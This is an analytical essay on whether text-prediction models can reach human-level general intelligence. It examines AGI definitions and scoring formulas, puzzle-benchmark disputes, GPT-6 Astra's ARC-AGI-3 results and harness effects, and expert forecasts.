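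Even if a child sees as many bytes as a language model reads, the two sets of data needn't teach equal amounts. Most of what a child sees each second is almost the same as what it saw the second before. LeCun considers this repetition an advantage, because a learner can use it to discover how objects behave. If he is right, the number of bytes isn't what matters, and comparing byte counts can't by itself show that text is insufficient.

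The example of blind people challenges the argument more directly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and that their example is evidence against attributing human intelligence to abundant sensory data. They receive far less visual information, or none, and still develop human intelligence. This doesn't prove that text alone is enough, since they also touch things, move around and deal with other people. The same comment points out that leading models also train on images, which a count of text leaves out.

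If we count only words, language models receive far more data than people do. Frank (2023) estimates that a literate 20-year-old has encountered at most about 400 million words, while a child who hears little language may have encountered only 6 million by age five. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, or nearly 40,000 times the higher figure. Yet even the child with less language can learn the rules of a new board game. This suggests that current training methods use text very inefficiently, but it doesn't establish whether a model trained on nearly 40,000 times as many words will reach the same abilities.

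LeCun's alternative, JEPA, still learns by prediction. According to The Next Web, he objects to predicting video pixel by pixel because a scene contains too much unpredictable detail, so the model produces a blurry average. JEPA instead learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. If he is right, the best way forward may be to keep prediction but change what a model predicts and what it learns from.

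### Puzzles that reasoning models failed

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

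Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on moderately difficult puzzles, but both failed completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong after a few moves in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training.

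The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, criticised the test's design. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. The test also required models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, and the longest solutions didn't fit within the permitted length. In the reply's own test, several models did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks.

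The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the output limit explains only some of the other failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. The models still failed, even though that is well within the limit of 64,000. A solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens and couldn't fit.

Listing 1,023 moves without a mistake tests accuracy as much as reasoning. To get the whole list right half the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.07% per move. Many people who understand the puzzle would make a mistake somewhere. But a model that writes a correct program for the puzzle may be recalling one of the many published solutions. The finding that models write less reasoning on harder puzzles is harder to dismiss, but it could come from how developers trained them on when to stop.

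None of this tests next-token prediction by itself. The Apple researchers studied models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Reinforcement learning may or may not add new abilities, but it can change how long a model reasons and when it stops without a solution. Many current systems can also run programs, search for facts and check their own work. If such a system fails at a puzzle, the cause could be next-token prediction, the later training or a missing tool. If it succeeds, as OpenAI's agents did with the Navier–Stokes proof, we can't tell how much pretraining alone would have achieved.

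## What human-level general cognition would be, and how near current systems are

People usually call human-level general cognition *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on the model as the point when AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize had given Astra one of its most impressive scores, but declined to call the model AGI in its published analysis of the result. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

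### Four definitions of AGI

One definition is about range. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", in a passage quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To test for it, researchers would compare a system with people on as many different tasks as possible. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the idea into a formula:

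generality = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, Q is the mix of tasks that matter, and generality is the average of f(t) over Q. On this view, evaluators can measure generality without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results. But somebody has to choose Q, and the choice changes the score. A model that scores 0.9 on writing and 0.1 on planning repairs has a generality of 0.5 if the two count equally, and 0.74 if writing makes up four-fifths of the mix.

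Dhar and colleagues also warn that two models can have the same average score when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They measure how widely a model's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and count a narrower spread as more general. This can't replace a measure of capability. If one model solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and another does the same up to twice that difficulty, their formula gives the second model about a third of the first's generality.

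François Chollet, who released the first ARC test in 2019, treats learning as better evidence of intelligence than skill, because a system can do well at a familiar task by applying memorised patterns. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the nature of intelligence is "precisely to adapt to things you don't expect". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Testing for it would mean giving a system unfamiliar problems and measuring how much experience it needs to solve them.

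*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of statistical analysis of many different cognitive tests. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, so many graduates would probably fall short. The co-authors include both Eric Schmidt, who forecast that each new generation of models would multiply capability by two to four, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning.

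OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Evidence would come from tests such as GDPval, or from the share of paid projects on which clients would accept the AI's work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

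### Whether GPT-5 has twice the general intelligence of GPT-4

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of ten abilities a tenth of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
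| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled. GPT-5 also did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no weighting puts it behind. But the size of its lead depends on the weights. Speed and memory retrieval didn't improve, while reasoning went from 0 to 7, which has no finite ratio. Different weights could make GPT-5 look anywhere from no better than GPT-4 to a thousand times as good. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and say that other weightings could be reasonable.

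Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, including two for working memory. GPT-4 was rated as unable to do either. Without those points, GPT-5's total would be 45, or 1.7 times GPT-4's 27. A person who regains their sight can do many new things, but few people would say the person has become more intelligent.

The result also depends on how one averages the ten scores. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs to be adequate at everything, and uses a family of averages that penalise imbalance:

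average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is ½, scores of 100 and 0 average 25 instead of 50. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati's preferred measure combines the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
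|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 2.1 |
| p = ½ | 16% | 50% | 3.1 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% | 3.4 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | about 0.2% | 16% | about 70 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one percentage point above the published total, and rounds GPT-4's geometric mean down to 0. Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean should also be 0, because it scored zero for storing memories and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. He avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of the full score. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric means would have been about 9% for GPT-4 and 39% for GPT-5, a ratio of about 4.

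Fourati supports the combined measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5% on that test.

GPT-5 scores twice as high as GPT-4 under one set of weights and one averaging method. The results don't show that this combination is the right one for measuring general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

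### Whether all minds fit on one line

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no choice of weights would solve the problem. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. There are a great many kinds of both, and nobody has a principled way to list or weigh them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

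Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that abilities don't always rise together. Many animals are excellent at a few things that matter for their survival and poor at most others, and language models surpass people in some ways but struggle with tasks as basic as counting. If abilities did always rise together, the choice of formula would matter less, because most sensible formulas would rank minds in much the same way.

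There is evidence against them, at least for AI. In Ho and colleagues' analysis of the larger tests, a single number for each model accounted for about 81% of the variation in results. But the analysis compared only language models, which companies build in similar ways from similar text, so a scale that ranks them well may not work for people. We can still rank two minds without a common scale if one is at least as good as the other at everything, as GPT-5 was on the ten abilities. That doesn't work for GPT-5 and a person, because GPT-5 can read a long contract far faster but, unlike the person, won't remember it next week.

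If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "human-level" describes a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a point that every improving system must pass. They expect AI to have a *strange intelligence*, which surpasses people in some areas and makes mistakes in others that few people would make. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work they build on, warns that people who wait for an AI to behave like a person before they worry about superintelligence might be caught off guard.

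Their argument also implies that a single result can't show whether a model has general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence, so one absurd mistake doesn't rule it out in a model. A high score on an IQ test doesn't establish it either. Someone who wants to know whether AI can replace a particular kind of worker can instead test the abilities that job needs.

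### The results on ARC-AGI-3

When Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in 2024, it called the belief that "scale is all you need" inaccurate. Chollet said the models of the time memorised millions of patterns, which worked well until they were given something new. ARC-AGI-3 tests for that weakness with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover how each game works, infer the goal and then plan how to reach it.

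ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that humans can solve all of them. When ARC Prize (2026) released the test in March, it reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%, and a revision in April raised the best score to 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The best score therefore doubled about seven or eight times in under six months, depending on the starting figure, which is a good reason not to treat the score as proportional to intelligence.

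Astra also scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
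|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness multiplied the same model's score by 5.6, with no further training. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning. Many news reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW's own coverage had also made. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an eightfold rise.

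More reasoning didn't always help on the standard harness, where low effort did worse than no reasoning. It didn't always cost more either. The run at maximum effort had the best score and the lowest cost, at $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost $49,791.

Researchers quoted by Live Science suspected OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until one produces a high score. OpenAI's announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in an early draft and 99.9% in the final version. Those figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the highest of the six results. On the Provider Adapter, all six are within about three points of one another, so choosing among them affects the score far less than the choice of harness does.

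Astra also learned the games quickly. Running on the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models fail at anything new.

ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what leading models can do. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The test's games are small, their rules never vary at random and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems in the world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

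Astra's success doesn't show that scale alone is enough, either. ARC Prize compared finished products, so its scores can't be used to separate the effect of more data and compute from that of new training methods. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize still thought reaching AGI would take new ideas.

### What current systems still lack

Storing long-term memories is the clearest gap. An evaluator might ask a model to summarise the ending of a story from the day before, or to follow a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability. Developers compensate by letting models read long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on jobs that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

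Astra's scores rose sharply when it could keep its reasoning, which suggests that even short-term memory matters a great deal. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester call Astra an early form of AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, but they concede that the learning they observed was confined to a single session and that collaboration was unreliable.

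One could reply that it doesn't matter where a memory is stored. Many people with poor memories do their jobs well because they keep good notes. If a model with good notes improved as much over six months as a new employee does, the missing ability would matter little to an employer. The ARC games are too short to show whether a model would improve that much.

It's less clear whether models still need more examples than people to learn something. ARC Prize counted Astra's moves in each game, but not its earlier training. A human player also brings years of experience, but has read only a tiny fraction of the words a model is trained on. Astra can therefore be more efficient than people at learning a new game even if its training took far more data than a person takes in while growing up.

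Efficiency also depends on what one counts, since taking fewer moves doesn't mean using fewer resources. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. The comparison overstates the gap, because Astra's price covers much more than electricity.

The main tests hardly cover unfamiliar physical settings. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities, including smell, touch and control of the body. Hendrycks and colleagues left these three out because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, which doesn't require a body and includes working out how a shape will look when rotated. We can't tell from Astra's success at games on a screen whether it could direct a robot to make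 breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Models also still state falsehoods with confidence. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal tests showed a drop from 12.2% to 4.2%. The two tests evidently measure different things, but both show a large improvement.

Evidence on economic work is mixed. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves OpenAI's own definition of AGI largely untested, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. On the company's general index, it was level with Sol, behind models from Anthropic and Meta. Artificial Analysis revised that index days later, and Astra shared first place on the revised version. The best published result on freelance projects came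 from another model, and evaluators accepted its work on about one in six projects.

The AGI Society also reviewed the evidence on Astra and concluded that it doesn't yet support calling the model AGI. Diario TI notes that the society distinguishes between what a system has failed to do and what nobody has tested. Older models failed the memory tests, while the main problem for physical settings is a lack of tests.

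### Forecasts, and the ones that have failed

The best-known doubters have different reasons. Yann LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French publication Alliancy. His main objections concern the limits of text and of text prediction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that a model trained to imitate people has no real goal and doesn't learn from the consequences of its actions. On the same podcast a month later, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away, partly because people can't tell a model something and expect it to remember.

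Sutton and Karpathy spoke before the ARC-AGI-3 results, but those results don't refute their complaint that models don't keep learning while people use them. The results are stronger evidence against Chollet's 2024 claim that models fail on anything new. In October 2026, TechRadar published Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, which repeats Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. That podcast remark is old, so it isn't evidence of what he thinks now. He reviewed ARC Prize's September analysis, which takes a much more favourable view of Astra, before it was published.

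Within days of Astra's release, Marcus disputed that it was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. In 2018, he had called deep learning superficial, citing how tiny changes to images that people recognise easily can fool a program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such mistakes expose blind spots and don't by themselves show a lack of intelligence.

The laboratories' forecasts are much bolder, but the most specific ones are about automating research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that can do all AI research from AGI, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. The laboratories could therefore meet their targets with a system that still lacks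 some ordinary human abilities.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, however, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Astra's results are evidence against this view if reinforcement learning and written reasoning count as current approaches. If they count as new ideas, the majority may have been right about scaling even if AGI arrives soon.

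In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would arrive, defining AGI as AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put its arrival in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. These dates are late partly because the definition is demanding. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

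Some optimistic predictions have failed too. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. Two years later, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 scored 0.5% on games that ordinary people could solve. One test can't settle how intelligent a system is, but a system smarter than every human should have scored higher. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues more cautiously predicted that no system was likely to reach 100% on their ten abilities within a year. That prediction appears to have held, since even Forrester's analysts, who called Astra an early AGI, didn't find that Astra could learn beyond a single session.
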